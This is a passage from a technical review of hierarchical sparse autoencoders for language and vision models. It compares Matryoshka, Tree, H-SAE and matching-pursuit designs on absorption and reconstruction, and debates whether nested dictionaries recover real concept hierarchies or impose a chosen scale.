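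In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, using 500 million tokens and 24,576 latents in trees of two or four levels. They compared these with TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs at an L0 between roughly 32 and 80. They set the average number of active latents at each level of a Tree SAE to match what they had measured in the corresponding Matryoshka SAE. Their plots of the benchmark scores give the following ranking of averages.

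| Test | Tree SAE | Matching pursuit SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | About level with Matryoshka, better than TopK | Clearly worse than TopK |
| Similarity between latents (a sign of composition) | Slightly higher than Matryoshka, much lower than TopK | Higher than TopK |
| Reconstruction | Better than Matryoshka and TopK | Best |
| Automated interpretability | About level with Matryoshka | Lowest |

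The gate adds links without an obvious loss in quality, and the Tree SAE reconstructs better than a Matryoshka SAE. The gate makes absorption much rarer than nesting does only in small dictionaries. At about 6,000 latents, the Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE on absorption, splitting and composition, but at 49,000 they were about equal. Its clearest lead was on the researchers' own test for genuine parent and child pairs.

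Cao and colleagues report that their SAE has many more dead latents than other designs, which they attribute to its rigid tree. Yet in a separate experiment with four levels, reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero at every level, while without it 8% of the third level stayed dead. The auxiliary loss probably explains why the main results were worse. The researchers applied it to all levels in that experiment but only to the first in the main results, because this improved reconstruction, though it left more latents dead. They doubt that better reassignment would solve the problem and suggest a softer gate, which would let a child fire a little when its parent is off.

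### Conflicting results on matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the MP-SAE was the only design to recover both levels of the paper's synthetic tree. On GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found that it had worse absorption and splitting than a plain TopK SAE, although a hierarchical design should reduce both faults. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things under different conditions.

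The synthetic test compares learned directions and activations with the true ones, using a dictionary with exactly as many latents as features. The GPT-2 test measures whether one latent detects a first letter, using a dictionary with 32 latents per dimension. Parents and children were exactly perpendicular in the synthetic tree, but nobody knows whether "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular inside GPT-2.

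The stopping rule also differed, and it may matter more. On the synthetic data, the MP-SAE continued until it had explained nearly everything, but on GPT-2 it had a maximum number of steps. If a dictionary has one latent along $p$ and another along $p + c$, then on the input $p + c$ the encoder picks the combined latent first, because it matches better (√2 against 1). That leaves nothing to explain, so the parent latent doesn't fire. Separate latents for $p$ and $c$ would need two steps, so a tight limit on steps favours the absorbed pair, $p$ and $p + c$.

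In the synthetic data, by contrast, the strengths of parent and child varied. No single combined direction could fit every input, but separate latents could still fit each one in two steps. This difference would explain both results, though neither paper tests it. Another possible explanation is that Cao and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for all the designs, and matching pursuit might have done better with different ones.

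The MP-SAE's poor composition score on GPT-2 is less damning than its poor absorption and splitting scores. The composition test penalises similar directions, which an MP-SAE is designed to allow as long as the latents don't fire together. That design doesn't excuse the absorption and splitting scores, which also agree with the weak results of matching pursuit in *SynthSAEBench*. For language models, the existing evidence therefore favours nested or gated dictionaries over matching pursuit for keeping general latents intact.

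### What each design fixes in advance

A related design comes from concept models, classifiers that first predict human-labelled concepts and then use them to make a decision. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts the H-SAE to find finer concepts beneath the labelled ones. Its HiSAE lets several children of one parent be active together. In artificial kitchen scenes, it found ingredients such as apples and, beneath them, variants such as red apples. The resulting model's scores averaged 0.80 on ingredients and 0.79 on variants, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages exclude discovered concepts that matched nothing on the researchers' list. In principle, one could repeat the construction to any depth, but the researchers tested only two discovered levels.

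| | Depth | Children per parent | Parents per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Number of cut-offs | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| H-SAE | Two levels | 16 or 64, one active at a time | One |
| MP-SAE | No fixed levels | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Tree SAE | Chosen maximum, two or four in the tests | Varies, set during training | One, or none |
| HiSAE | Two discovered levels in the tests | Fixed number, several active at a time | One |

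Each of these limits can conflict with the concepts in a text. An H-SAE with 16 children per parent has room for the days of the week but not for the countries of the world. Since only one child of each parent can be active at a time, the H-SAE suits alternatives such as breeds of dog better than properties that occur together. A passage about a large American airport would need two active children of the airport latent, one for the country and one for the size.

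Tree SAEs allow siblings to fire together, but Cao and colleagues found that they did so less than 3% of the time. In the two-level tree with an L0 of 32, no more than six of the 18,432 second-level latents could fire on a token, so siblings had few chances to fire together. The low rate is therefore only weak evidence that the H-SAE's rule does little harm.

The restriction to one parent is harder to relax. The Einstein latent, for example, would have to go under either science or Germany, and could then activate only when that parent did. A second copy under the other parent would cover the cases where only that parent is active, but it would bring back the duplication that a hierarchy is supposed to remove.

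The Tree SAE leaves more to training than the H-SAE does, since it fixes neither the number of children nor their parents. But it reassigns children based on reconstruction error rather than meaning, so a parent gains children by firing often or reconstructing badly. A dense latent would therefore tend to collect many children, whether or not they are related to one another.

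## How can one tell whether a learned hierarchy is real?

A diagram of parent and child latents can support three different claims. The first is that some latents in the dictionary are general and others are specific versions of them. The second is that the network's activations group corgis with other dogs, whichever dictionary a researcher fits to them. The third is that later layers use the "dog" part of a corgi's representation in their computations. Most published tests address only the first claim.

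### Activation coverage

The usual rule for linking two latents is activation coverage, which means that the parent fires whenever the child does. Cao and colleagues write the coverage of a child $c$ by a parent $p$ as

$$S_{cov}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both } p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}}{\text{number of tokens on which } c \text{ fires}}$$

and infer a link when the score is above a chosen threshold. The score depends on the order of the pair. A "dog" latent that fires on every corgi covers "corgi" completely, while "corgi" covers only a small part of "dog".

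Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced, also takes the strength of firing into account. It compares the activations of two latents only on tokens where a given one of them fires. The original version does this once for each latent and keeps the larger value, so it doesn't show which latent is the parent. For their TinyStories trees, Bussmann and colleagues used only the tokens on which the child fires:

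$$\frac{\sum f_p(x) f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum f_p(x)^2} \sqrt{\sum f_c(x)^2}}$$

They then multiplied the result by the child's highest activation divided by the parent's, and linked the pair if the product exceeded 0.6.

If each latent always fires at a single strength, the similarity is the square root of the coverage, so before the multiplication a parent can reach the 0.6 threshold by firing on only 36% of the child's tokens. But the multiplication rules out any parent whose highest activation is more than about 1.7 times its child's, however well the two match. Bussmann and colleagues hoped the multiplication would give less weight to latents that barely fire. Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the measure on their own test of hierarchy, and this version did worst. The best version ignored activation strength and left out the multiplication, so it depends only on coverage.

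Several parents can pass the threshold for one child, so the links form a graph, and the displayed tree keeps only each child's highest-scoring parent. Coverage also misses a parent that does not fire on its child's tokens because of absorption. Taking the parent from a narrower dictionary, as in the TinyStories trees, partly avoids this problem.

### Parents that cover unrelated children

Cao and colleagues object that false parent-child pairs can also have high coverage. One of their examples is a dense latent in a four-level Tree SAE, where a child can fire only when its parent does. The latent fires on 20% of tokens, has no readable meaning, and lies close to the direction along which the activations vary most. Most of the readable latents they examined as its children had perfect coverage, though they had nothing in common with it.

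Their other case is a non-dense latent that fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. It has three children by coverage. Two are more specific latents for time words, including one for Monday, but the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The "time" latent also fires on those words, but only faintly.

Density alone can't explain the perfect scores in the first case, because a latent that fires on 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of an unrelated child's tokens by chance. The Tree SAE's gate may be responsible, since it guarantees perfect coverage for every child assigned to a parent, even if the two are unrelated. But the gate isn't the only source of misleading scores, because Cao and colleagues also found an unrelated pair with coverage of about 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no gate.

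### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which requires the directions of both latents to help build the child's concept. If $d^*$ is the true direction of that concept, $d_c$ the child's decoder direction and $d_p$ the parent's, all of length 1, the score is

$$S_{res}(p, c) = \min(d^* \cdot d_c, \; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

Suppose the true direction for "corgi" is the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular corgi-specific one, rescaled to length 1. A parent along "dog" and a child along the corgi-specific part each score 0.71, so the pair scores 0.71. An unrelated parent scores 0. If the child has absorbed the parent and points along the whole sum, the child scores 1 and the parent 0.71, so the pair still scores 0.71. The reconstruction condition therefore can't detect absorption, but coverage can, because an absorbed parent doesn't activate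 on corgis.

An example from Cao and colleagues also shows why they keep both conditions. After the Monday latent itself, the latent whose direction is closest to the concept "Monday" is one for numerical prefixes, which fires on the tokens "Mon" and "Poly". The "time" latent is the next closest, so the prefix latent would look like the better parent if direction were the only test.

Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in a real network, so the researchers estimate it with a probe. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and use its weights as $d^*$. For ten apparent children of the dense latent, the dense latent's direction was far from the probe's. It ranked only within about the top 20,000 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents by closeness to the probe's direction.

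The probe has two weaknesses. First, it learns what separates the child's tokens from the rest, which may not be the whole concept. If the corgi-specific part is enough to pick out corgis, the probe may give "dog" little weight, and a genuine parent would then score low. Second, the probe's labels come from the child latent, so if that latent fires on a meaningless mixture of tokens, the "true direction" will describe that mixture.

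To compare designs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents per dictionary from the half of the latents that fire more often. They found each parent's children by masked cosine similarity and, in Tree SAEs, also by the stored links. A parent-child pair passed if both directions were among the five in the dictionary closest to the child's probe. They plot the shares of passing pairs but don't give the numbers. Tree SAEs had a much larger share than TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs with either method of finding children, and the stored links did slightly better than masked cosine similarity.

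Training the Tree SAE pushes it towards passing this test. The gate guarantees coverage for its stored links, and Cao and colleagues chose the nested loss to satisfy the reconstruction condition. They argue mathematically that the two together discourage unrelated parents. But under their argument, the parent could still learn the child's concept by itself, in which case the child contributes nothing and the reconstruction score is 0. They acknowledge that some stored pairs still fail. The result is good evidence that the design works as intended, but the test doesn't compare the learned hierarchy with one from outside the dictionary.

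### Tests by outside researchers

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six SAE designs developed by others. They trained the SAEs on image representations from three models, including CLIP. The H-SAE stores its own links. For the other designs, they used 500,000 images to build each hierarchy from how often one latent fires when another does, then evaluated it on 500,000 other images.

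Besides coverage, they also require that a child be more specific than its parent and that siblings resemble one another. When parent and child both fire, the parent should usually fire at least as strongly as the child. An active parent should often have an active child, and their activations should rise together.

The table shows the size of the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

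| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents on the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka SAE (nested widths) | 1,012 | 2 |
| MSAE (nested numbers of active latents) | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0, by design |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary TopK SAE already contained sensible families, with specific children and similar siblings, but its parents and children rarely fired together and their strengths were poorly matched. The Matryoshka SAE's parents and children fired together more often, but the children were no more specific than chance would predict. Only MSAE had a substantial third level. Specificity differed clearly between its top two levels but was about the same among deeper latents. Matching pursuit discourages similar latents from firing together, so the rule for drawing links partly explains why its hierarchy was empty.

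Grandien and colleagues found that the H-SAE's children were almost always less specific than their parents or had no clear meaning, although the gate made them fire together as intended. This conflicts with the claim by Muchane and colleagues that the H-SAE learns a semantic hierarchy. The experiments differ a great deal, however, since Muchane and colleagues used text and about 16,000 parents, while Grandien and colleagues used images and 361 parents. The measure of specificity is also indirect. It counts a latent as specific if the images on which it fires have similar representations, so a narrow concept that appears in very different pictures would count as general. Still, the result shows that a gate can make two latents behave like parent and child without giving them related meanings.

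Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" absorption that coverage can't detect. The parent still fires on the child's inputs, but more weakly as the child fires more strongly. This corresponds to a $\delta$ between 0 and 1 in the earlier construction, where $\delta$ was the amount of the general feature that moves into the specific latent. Nested designs reduced complete absorption but remained prone to the soft kind. But a mismatch in strength isn't always a fault. Given a picture of an egg, a model may reasonably be more confident that it shows an egg than that it has anything to do with chickens.

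### When does one direction replace several?

The tests so far start with latents and check whether they form a hierarchy. In *HiPACE*, a preprint from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues start with a hierarchy in the data and ask when an SAE should represent it by the parent alone. By the calculation given earlier, using only the parent gives a lower loss than using a latent for each of the $k$ active children once the sparsity penalty per active latent exceeds $k\alpha^2/(k-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the length of each child's private part. This threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two active children and falls towards $\alpha^2$ as more become active. With only one active child, the parent alone always gives a higher loss, because it incurs the same sparsity penalty and reconstructs less.

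Zhang and colleagues call this parent-only solution "absorption", a term that usually means the silencing of a general latent. In all 30 settings with artificial data, the observed boundary was within about 5% of the formula. That check compares the same two losses input by input, so it mostly confirms the arithmetic. Trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had 16 children per family, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the private parts.

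### From the dictionary to the activations

A test of the activations needs a hierarchy that doesn't come from the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues took families such as fruit and its members from WordNet, and used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. For each family, they measured how closely the dictionary's directions matched the parent's direction in the activations and subtracted the average match for the children. This gap should be larger for families with a lower estimated boundary, because using the parent alone then becomes favorable sooner.

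The researchers developed the measure on 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. With family size held constant, the rank correlation between boundary and gap in the new families was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. The researchers then replaced each family's children with random children from other families, and repeated this 500 times. None of these random groupings produced as strong a correlation, so the result depends on real families, not just on grouping words.

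However, this measure replaced one that had failed. Before collecting data, Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction about how often the members of a family share the same strongest latent. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41. They attribute much of the failure to family size, since the members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance, but concede that the theory may also fail to transfer to real dictionaries. The test on new families makes it unlikely that the later result came from searching through measures until one worked. But that test covers only one small model, and the random groupings don't rule out other differences, such as how common the words are.

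The correlation supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. The formula requires the number of children active at once, but the researchers use the size of the family instead. The two can differ, since a text about apples need not mention bananas or pears. With family size held constant, the estimated boundary depends almost entirely on $\alpha$, which measures how far the children spread around their shared direction. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the dictionary favours the shared direction more in tight families. A tight family could also be a cluster of similar words with no separate parent concept. A stronger test would check whether the word "fruit" activates the shared direction without activating the part specific to any one fruit.

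*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* compares features from image models with the ImageNet taxonomy, a hierarchy of object categories, and reports that the models' activations implicitly encode it. Because the taxonomy is independent of the SAE, this is better evidence about the network than any score based on the dictionary alone. But corgis look like other dogs, so a model that represented only visual similarity would also reproduce part of the taxonomy.

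A hierarchy can be real in a network's activations even if people would not group the concepts that way. Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" latent in CLIP whose children fire on swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. This grouping is wrong as a taxonomy of objects, but it probably describes CLIP correctly, because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for these scenes.

### Does the network compute with it?

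Only interventions can show that later layers use a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues added a family's parent direction to the activations at layer 6 of Pythia-160M and measured the margin by which the model favoured the parent category's name over alternatives. The median margin rose by 0.0523. Reversing the direction lowered it by 0.0474, and random directions had almost no effect, so the parent direction affects what the model predicts.

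Adding a child's direction also raised the margin by 0.0523. This is unsurprising because the child's direction contains the parent's, but it means the experiment can't separate a general concept of fruit from the representations of particular fruits. Removing the parent direction lowered the margin by only 0.0086. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to the family's directions as a group and leave open whether the model needs those directions when processing ordinary text.

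The spelling experiment by Chanin and colleagues comes closer. In it, the "short" latent influenced the first letter through its "starts with S" component. This is good evidence that the model uses a general component inside a specific latent, but the experiment covers only spelling and doesn't test whether the rest of the latent works independently.

Zhang and colleagues propose making the parent and child directions perpendicular, then intervening on them. If the model uses the hierarchy in its computation, removing the "fruit" part from "apple" should impair predictions that hold for any fruit but not those specific to apples. Removing the part specific to apples should do the reverse, so that the model treats an apple as an unspecified fruit.

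## Does nesting remove the choice of scale or move it elsewhere?

Even if a network contains a real hierarchy, people may still have to decide which level to look at. With an ordinary SAE, researchers choose the width before training, choose which active latents to cite when they explain what a model did, and decide whether the latents they found are the right ones. A dictionary with several levels could remove some of these decisions and leave others to people.

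### What researchers still have to set

The table leaves out settings such as the learning rate and lists only those that affect how coarse or fine the latents are.

| Method | Settings that affect scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Width; L0 |
| Meta-SAE | Width and L0 of the first SAE; number of meta-latents; meta-latents active per latent |
| Matryoshka SAE | Total width; L0; number and sizes of levels; weight of each level |
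| MSAE, HierarchicalTopK | Width; the numbers of active latents to train on; the weight of each |
| H-SAE | Number of parents; parents active per input; children per parent; size of each parent's subspace; weight of the parents' own reconstruction |
| Tree SAE | Total width; depth; size of each level; latents active at each level |

Every method with several levels has more settings than an ordinary SAE, and some of the chosen values have little justification. Muchane and colleagues gave the parents' own reconstruction a weight of 0.1 because the parents have less capacity than the full dictionary. That is a reason to set the weight below 1, but it doesn't explain the choice of 0.1.

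How much the result depends on the settings matters more than how many settings there are. In an ordinary SAE, a researcher who increases the width gains specific latents and loses general ones. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption stayed low up to 65,536 latents, so a researcher can use the widest dictionary the budget allows. Width then mostly stops being a choice of scale, which is a gain, but the researcher still has to choose the levels, weights and L0.

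Users of large releases such as Gemma Scope 2 still have to choose the width and sparsity of a nested dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 and at three target values of L0.

### How much the levels matter

Bussmann and colleagues tested their design choices with ablations, experiments that change one part at a time. They trained each variant on 200 million tokens, using the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as in their main experiment. The standard design has five levels with equal weights. They plot the scores without giving numbers, so the table shows only the direction of each change. Reconstruction here means how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructed activations.

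| Change to the standard design | Absorption | Text prediction | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | Worse | Better | No change mentioned |
| Ten levels | Slightly better | Much worse | Much worse |
| Weights proportional to the number of new latents | Worse | Better, close to BatchTopK | No change mentioned |
| Random cut-offs | About the same | About the same | About the same |

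They conclude that "the exact number of groups is not critical" and that five is a reasonable compromise. In support of this view, using three levels instead of five still gives something between a standard Matryoshka SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, and the random cut-offs did almost as well as the fixed ones, so researchers can benefit from nesting without finding one exact set of levels.

But "not critical" understates the effect of ten levels, which made two of the three measures much worse. With more levels, absorption consistently falls and the language model predicts text less well. The number of levels therefore sets a trade-off between general latents and faithful reconstruction, and someone has to choose the balance.

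The ablation also changed the size of the innermost level along with the number of levels. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the innermost level has 8,192 latents in the three-level version, 2,048 in the five-level version and 384 in the ten-level version. A level of 384 latents has to mix many features that it can't represent separately, so the ten-level version may be hard to interpret because its inner levels are so small, not because there are ten levels. An experiment with ten levels and an innermost level of 2,048 latents would separate the two explanations.

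The apparent conflict between the results on weights and the earlier finding of Chanin and colleagues that giving inner levels less weight improves a Matryoshka SAE may come from the size of the reduction. With the five standard levels, the proportional rule gives the innermost level about 6% of the outermost level's weight, while the best multiplier that Chanin and colleagues found gives it about 32%. Both results are consistent with a moderate reduction helping and a severe one bringing absorption back.

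Random cut-offs are the best evidence that the exact positions don't matter, because the cut-offs change with each batch. A researcher still has to choose the distribution they are drawn from. Bussmann and colleagues also compared fixed and random cut-offs on dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, although they had found that differences between variants are larger at 65,000. The two kinds of cut-off might therefore differ more in a wider dictionary.

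None of these experiments varied L0 together with the levels. The two probably interact, because Zhang and colleagues' calculation suggests that an inner level lowers the sparsity penalty at which a dictionary starts to lose specific detail. If so, a researcher who changes the levels may have to choose L0 again.

### One text, several correct descriptions

An explanation of a model's behaviour usually cites a few active features. In a report for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of many widths but based their detailed analyses on the 4,096 latents of a single run. Someone who had picked another run would have cited different latents for the same text.

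*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the outputs of two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary fires on almost anything connected with the word "transform", including a sentence that defines an electrical transformer and a question about the robots in the Transformers films. The paper expresses this latent as a combination of latents from the widest dictionary. Its table lists five of them, with descriptions based on the texts that activate each one, and four of the five fire on the sentence about the electrical device.

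| Latent in the widest dictionary | Strength on the sentence |
|---|---|
| Electrical transformers | 0.299 |
| Transformation in general | 0.165 |
| Changing something | 0.055 |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.036 |

The sentence activates one latent from this group at one width and four at another. The finer description is more useful here, because the coarse latent mixes machines, mathematics and films.

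A nested dictionary also describes an input differently at different levels, but the descriptions don't contradict one another because each longer one contains the shorter ones. Suppose the levels of a Matryoshka SAE add "animal", "dog" and "corgi" in turn. On the word "corgi", one of these latents is active at the innermost level, two at the next level and three in the full dictionary. With separate dictionaries, "blue square" can replace "blue" and "square", and the reader has to work out how the two descriptions are related.

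But the full list, about 32 latents per token in one of the dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues trained, is too long to be an explanation, and nesting doesn't indicate where to stop. Explicit links between parents and children don't indicate this either. In an H-SAE that Muchane and colleagues trained, a parent latent for ratings has children for demographics, for particular agencies such as Nielsen, and for media such as television episodes. For a passage about Nielsen's figures, "ratings" and "a ratings agency" are both correct descriptions.

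Two dictionaries can also describe the same token differently for reasons other than scale. Muchane and colleagues compared an H-SAE and an ordinary SAE on a token about the creator of the Smurfs. The H-SAE used a parent latent for words that sound like "pay", a child latent for the token "Pey", and a latent for comic books. The ordinary SAE used latents for words ending in "ey", for words with "Pe", and for parts of artists' names. None of its 32 active latents represented comic books. Choosing a level would not settle which description is better.

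The right level can even depend on which computation one wants to explain. Smith's (2024) essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the meaning of a latent is its use in the network. Smith had looked at how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, where a verb has to agree with a noun that may be several words back. Several latents marked the noun as singular or plural, but many of the same latents seemed to represent something more specific in the passages that activated them most strongly. "Plural noun" is the right description for explaining the grammar of the clause, though the narrower description might be right for another computation that uses the same latent. Giving each latent a fixed level in a dictionary can't capture this change in role.

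### Where human concepts enter the tests

Someone also has to decide whether the latents are right. Researchers mostly do this with tests, and in most of these tests people chose the concepts in advance.

| Evidence | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | The letters of the alphabet, as the general features |
| Sparse probing, removal of misleading cues | Labels such as profession, language and sentiment |
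| Automated interpretability | The requirement that a short description in words can predict a latent |
| Recovery of hierarchies in text embeddings | Prefixes, geography and biological species |
| Families in *HiPACE* | The categories of WordNet |
| Reconstruction, text prediction, overlap between directions | No list of concepts |

Whether a dictionary passes an absorption test can depend on which concepts the test uses. Peng and colleagues measured how well latents detect the prefix "a" and the two-letter prefixes that begin with it. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the "a" latent fired on every "ah" case but on only 24% of "ab" cases, 34% of "ap" cases and 39% of "as" cases. Separate latents in the same dictionary caught 87% of the "ab" cases, 89% of the "ap" cases and 78% of the "as" cases. The dictionary therefore does badly on the single letter but well on the pairs. The standard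 absorption test uses single letters, so it would count only the poor result.

Tests that don't use a list of concepts don't single out any level as the right one. Reconstruction improves with width, and even a dictionary of random directions would have very little overlap between its features. Korznikov and colleagues found that, at an L0 of 160, random baselines remained competitive with a trained BatchTopK SAE on four common measures. A good score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary has learned the network's features at any scale.

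*SAE++* (2026), a paper on visual concepts in models that handle both images and text, defines the "prefix semantic mismatch" of a Matryoshka SAE as the gap between the space that the first latents span and the space of meanings that their level should capture. Calculating this gap requires knowing which meanings belong at that level. The Matryoshka loss doesn't specify them, so somebody has to supply them.

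Tests that use human concepts still have value, because people choose the concept but the result depends on the network's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues, for example, checked whether the model uses the first letter of "short". However, such checks cover only the concepts somebody thought to propose. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, since their evaluation relies on automated scores and doesn't test whether people find Matryoshka latents easier to work with.

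### The case that the levels are in the network

Bussmann and colleagues blame the problems of wide dictionaries on a short-sighted training objective rather than on the idea of a dictionary. A language model may use both the specific concept of a comma and the general concept of a punctuation mark. On this view, people had to choose a scale only because the sparsity penalty made specific latents displace general ones. Once training preserves the general latents, one dictionary can hold both, and asking which scale is right no longer makes sense. Their strongest evidence is the comparison of widths, in which nested dictionaries maintained their performance on almost every test as they grew.

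Muchane and colleagues offer a reason to expect levels. If networks build "corgi" from "dog", as in the geometry of Park and colleagues, a dictionary with parents and children copies a structure that already exists. However, Muchane and colleagues begin their argument for this design by observing that concepts meaningful to people often form hierarchies. Grandien and colleagues later found that H-SAE children were often no more specific than their parents, so the design alone does not guarantee such levels.

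Peng and colleagues make the stronger claim that even an ordinary SAE would eventually find every level. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ features, each with its own direction, and that no small group of directions is close to redundant. They also assume that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ features in many different proportions. Under these conditions, they prove that no dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and that any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$ active latents for some activations. They call the unique efficient features atomic.

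This theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, because they break its assumption about proportions. Every blue square contains "blue" and "square" in equal amounts, so a single direction fits all of them. This is why nine combined latents can reconstruct every shape with one active latent instead of two. If the two strengths varied independently, no single "blue square" latent could fit every case. Whether the theorem applies to a language model therefore depends on whether the model's features vary this freely, and nobody has established that they do.

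A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too narrow to hold all the features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which feature $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features after the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents and a suitable $K$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C \, T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. So wider dictionaries should add rarer features while keeping the common ones. A similar result holds for hierarchies, where it guarantees that the dictionary has latents that fire when the parent or a child is present. It doesn't fix their directions, because a child's direction can lose some of the parent's direction if the parent latent fires more strongly to compensate.

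The experiments partly support the theory. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary for one embedding model, and 69% for the other, had a match in every wider dictionary. Two directions matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, the same threshold as in the GPT-2 stitching experiments. When latents were matched by when they fired instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%. The matched directions are roughly 3,000 latents, about 2% of the widest dictionary, so it is unclear how many of the finer latents would persist in a still wider one.

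They also tested hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. On average, the dictionaries recovered every level best at a width of about 65,000 or 131,000. For the prefix "a", the general latent got worse as width grew, then improved in the widest dictionaries. If this pattern is common, splitting is a problem of intermediate widths, and the advice would be to make dictionaries wider.

But the researchers also raised $K$ with width, from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest. When they gave the narrower dictionaries the same $K$ as the widest, the dip for the prefix "a" disappeared. They suggest that too low a $K$ may be the main cause of splitting. That weakens the case that width determines scale, but makes L0, which someone still has to choose, more important. The experiments also used one vector per text instead of one per token, and did not include Matryoshka SAEs. They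 show that many features survive changes in width, but do not establish that nested levels match levels in the network.

### The case that scale depends on the question

Leask and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their stitching and meta-SAE experiments, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task, such as probing a model for a concept, removing knowledge from it or steering it. A Matryoshka SAE does not refute this advice but makes it easier to follow, because a researcher can try several levels of one dictionary instead of training several dictionaries. Leask and colleagues concede that their methods do not identify the right size for any given task.

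Smith doubts that there are simple concepts for a dictionary to find. Is "dog" a simple concept, or a compound of all the breeds? If "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, should the network have a separate feature for each, or one feature with variations? A nested dictionary can include both "dog" and "greyhound" instead of choosing between them, but it still represents their relationship in one particular way, which depends partly on the loss. With an ordinary SAE, the "greyhound" latent may contain the whole dog direction, while a nested loss encourages it to contain only what is specific to greyhounds.

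Smith adds that more detail doesn't always improve understanding. A dictionary with one latent for every data point would reconstruct the data perfectly but explain nothing. The essay compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see that this defeats the purpose of a number system. The nested loss guards against this extreme because latents that each represent a single data point would be useless at a level with room for only a few.

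Another objection is that some of what a system knows may not be present as a feature at any scale. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible positions, and no single variable has to contain the reason. If a language model has knowledge of this kind, researchers can't find it by looking for coarser or finer features.

Smith thought the strong hypothesis predicted that if a network has a definite set of features, dictionaries that are wide enough or well enough tuned should converge on it, but knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The persistent latents that Peng and colleagues found are evidence of partial convergence. In a later review of the essay, Smith was more confident that the hypothesis is wrong, and described SAEs as useful for exploration and approximation instead.

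A middle position is that people do choose the scale, but the choice is harmless as long as they state it. A researcher might report that a text activates latents for law and for money at the innermost level, and a latent for tax appeals at the full width. Anyone can check both statements, and a reader who wants more detail can look at the wider levels. Stating the scale works well for claims that a feature exists. If someone finds a latent that tracks deception and shows that it affects the model's answers, a finer dictionary may refine the finding but won't invalidate it.

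The position is weaker for claims that something is absent. An inner level with no latent for a dangerous topic may be too coarse to show one, and a wide ordinary dictionary may fail to show that a model treats "Lily" as a female name. Smith similarly distinguishes searching for examples of worrying behaviour from proving a model safe by listing all its features. Stating the level also helps little if the researcher chose it after seeing which level gave the most convincing result. Researchers could guard against this by fixing the level in advance or reporting whether the conclusion holds at the other levels.

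### Would the levels stay put?

One experiment could give much better evidence of whether nesting recovers levels or imposes them. Suppose a layer has about 2,000 general features and a much larger number of specific ones. A researcher trains two Matryoshka SAEs that differ only in the size of the innermost level, with 1,000 latents in one and 3,000 in the other. If the boundary between general and specific features exists in the network, the first SAE should place the remaining 1,000 general features in its second level, and the second should have 2,000 general latents and a distinct group of 1,000 specific ones in its innermost level. If the latents instead change from general to specific wherever the innermost level ends, the researcher created the boundary by choosing that level's size.

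Nobody appears to have published this test. Bussmann and colleagues varied the cut-offs in their ablations, but they compared benchmark scores, not which latents ended up at which level. Their dictionaries, with innermost levels of 384, 2,048 and 8,192 latents, would be suitable for the test.

In the closest published work, *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents keep their order when the random seed changes. In their Ordered SAE, every position in the dictionary is a possible cut-off, as in the nested dropout of Rippel and colleagues. They compared it with five-group Matryoshka SAEs whose cut-offs were either fixed or random. For each pair of runs, they matched the latents by direction and calculated the rank correlation between their positions, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the positions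 are unrelated.

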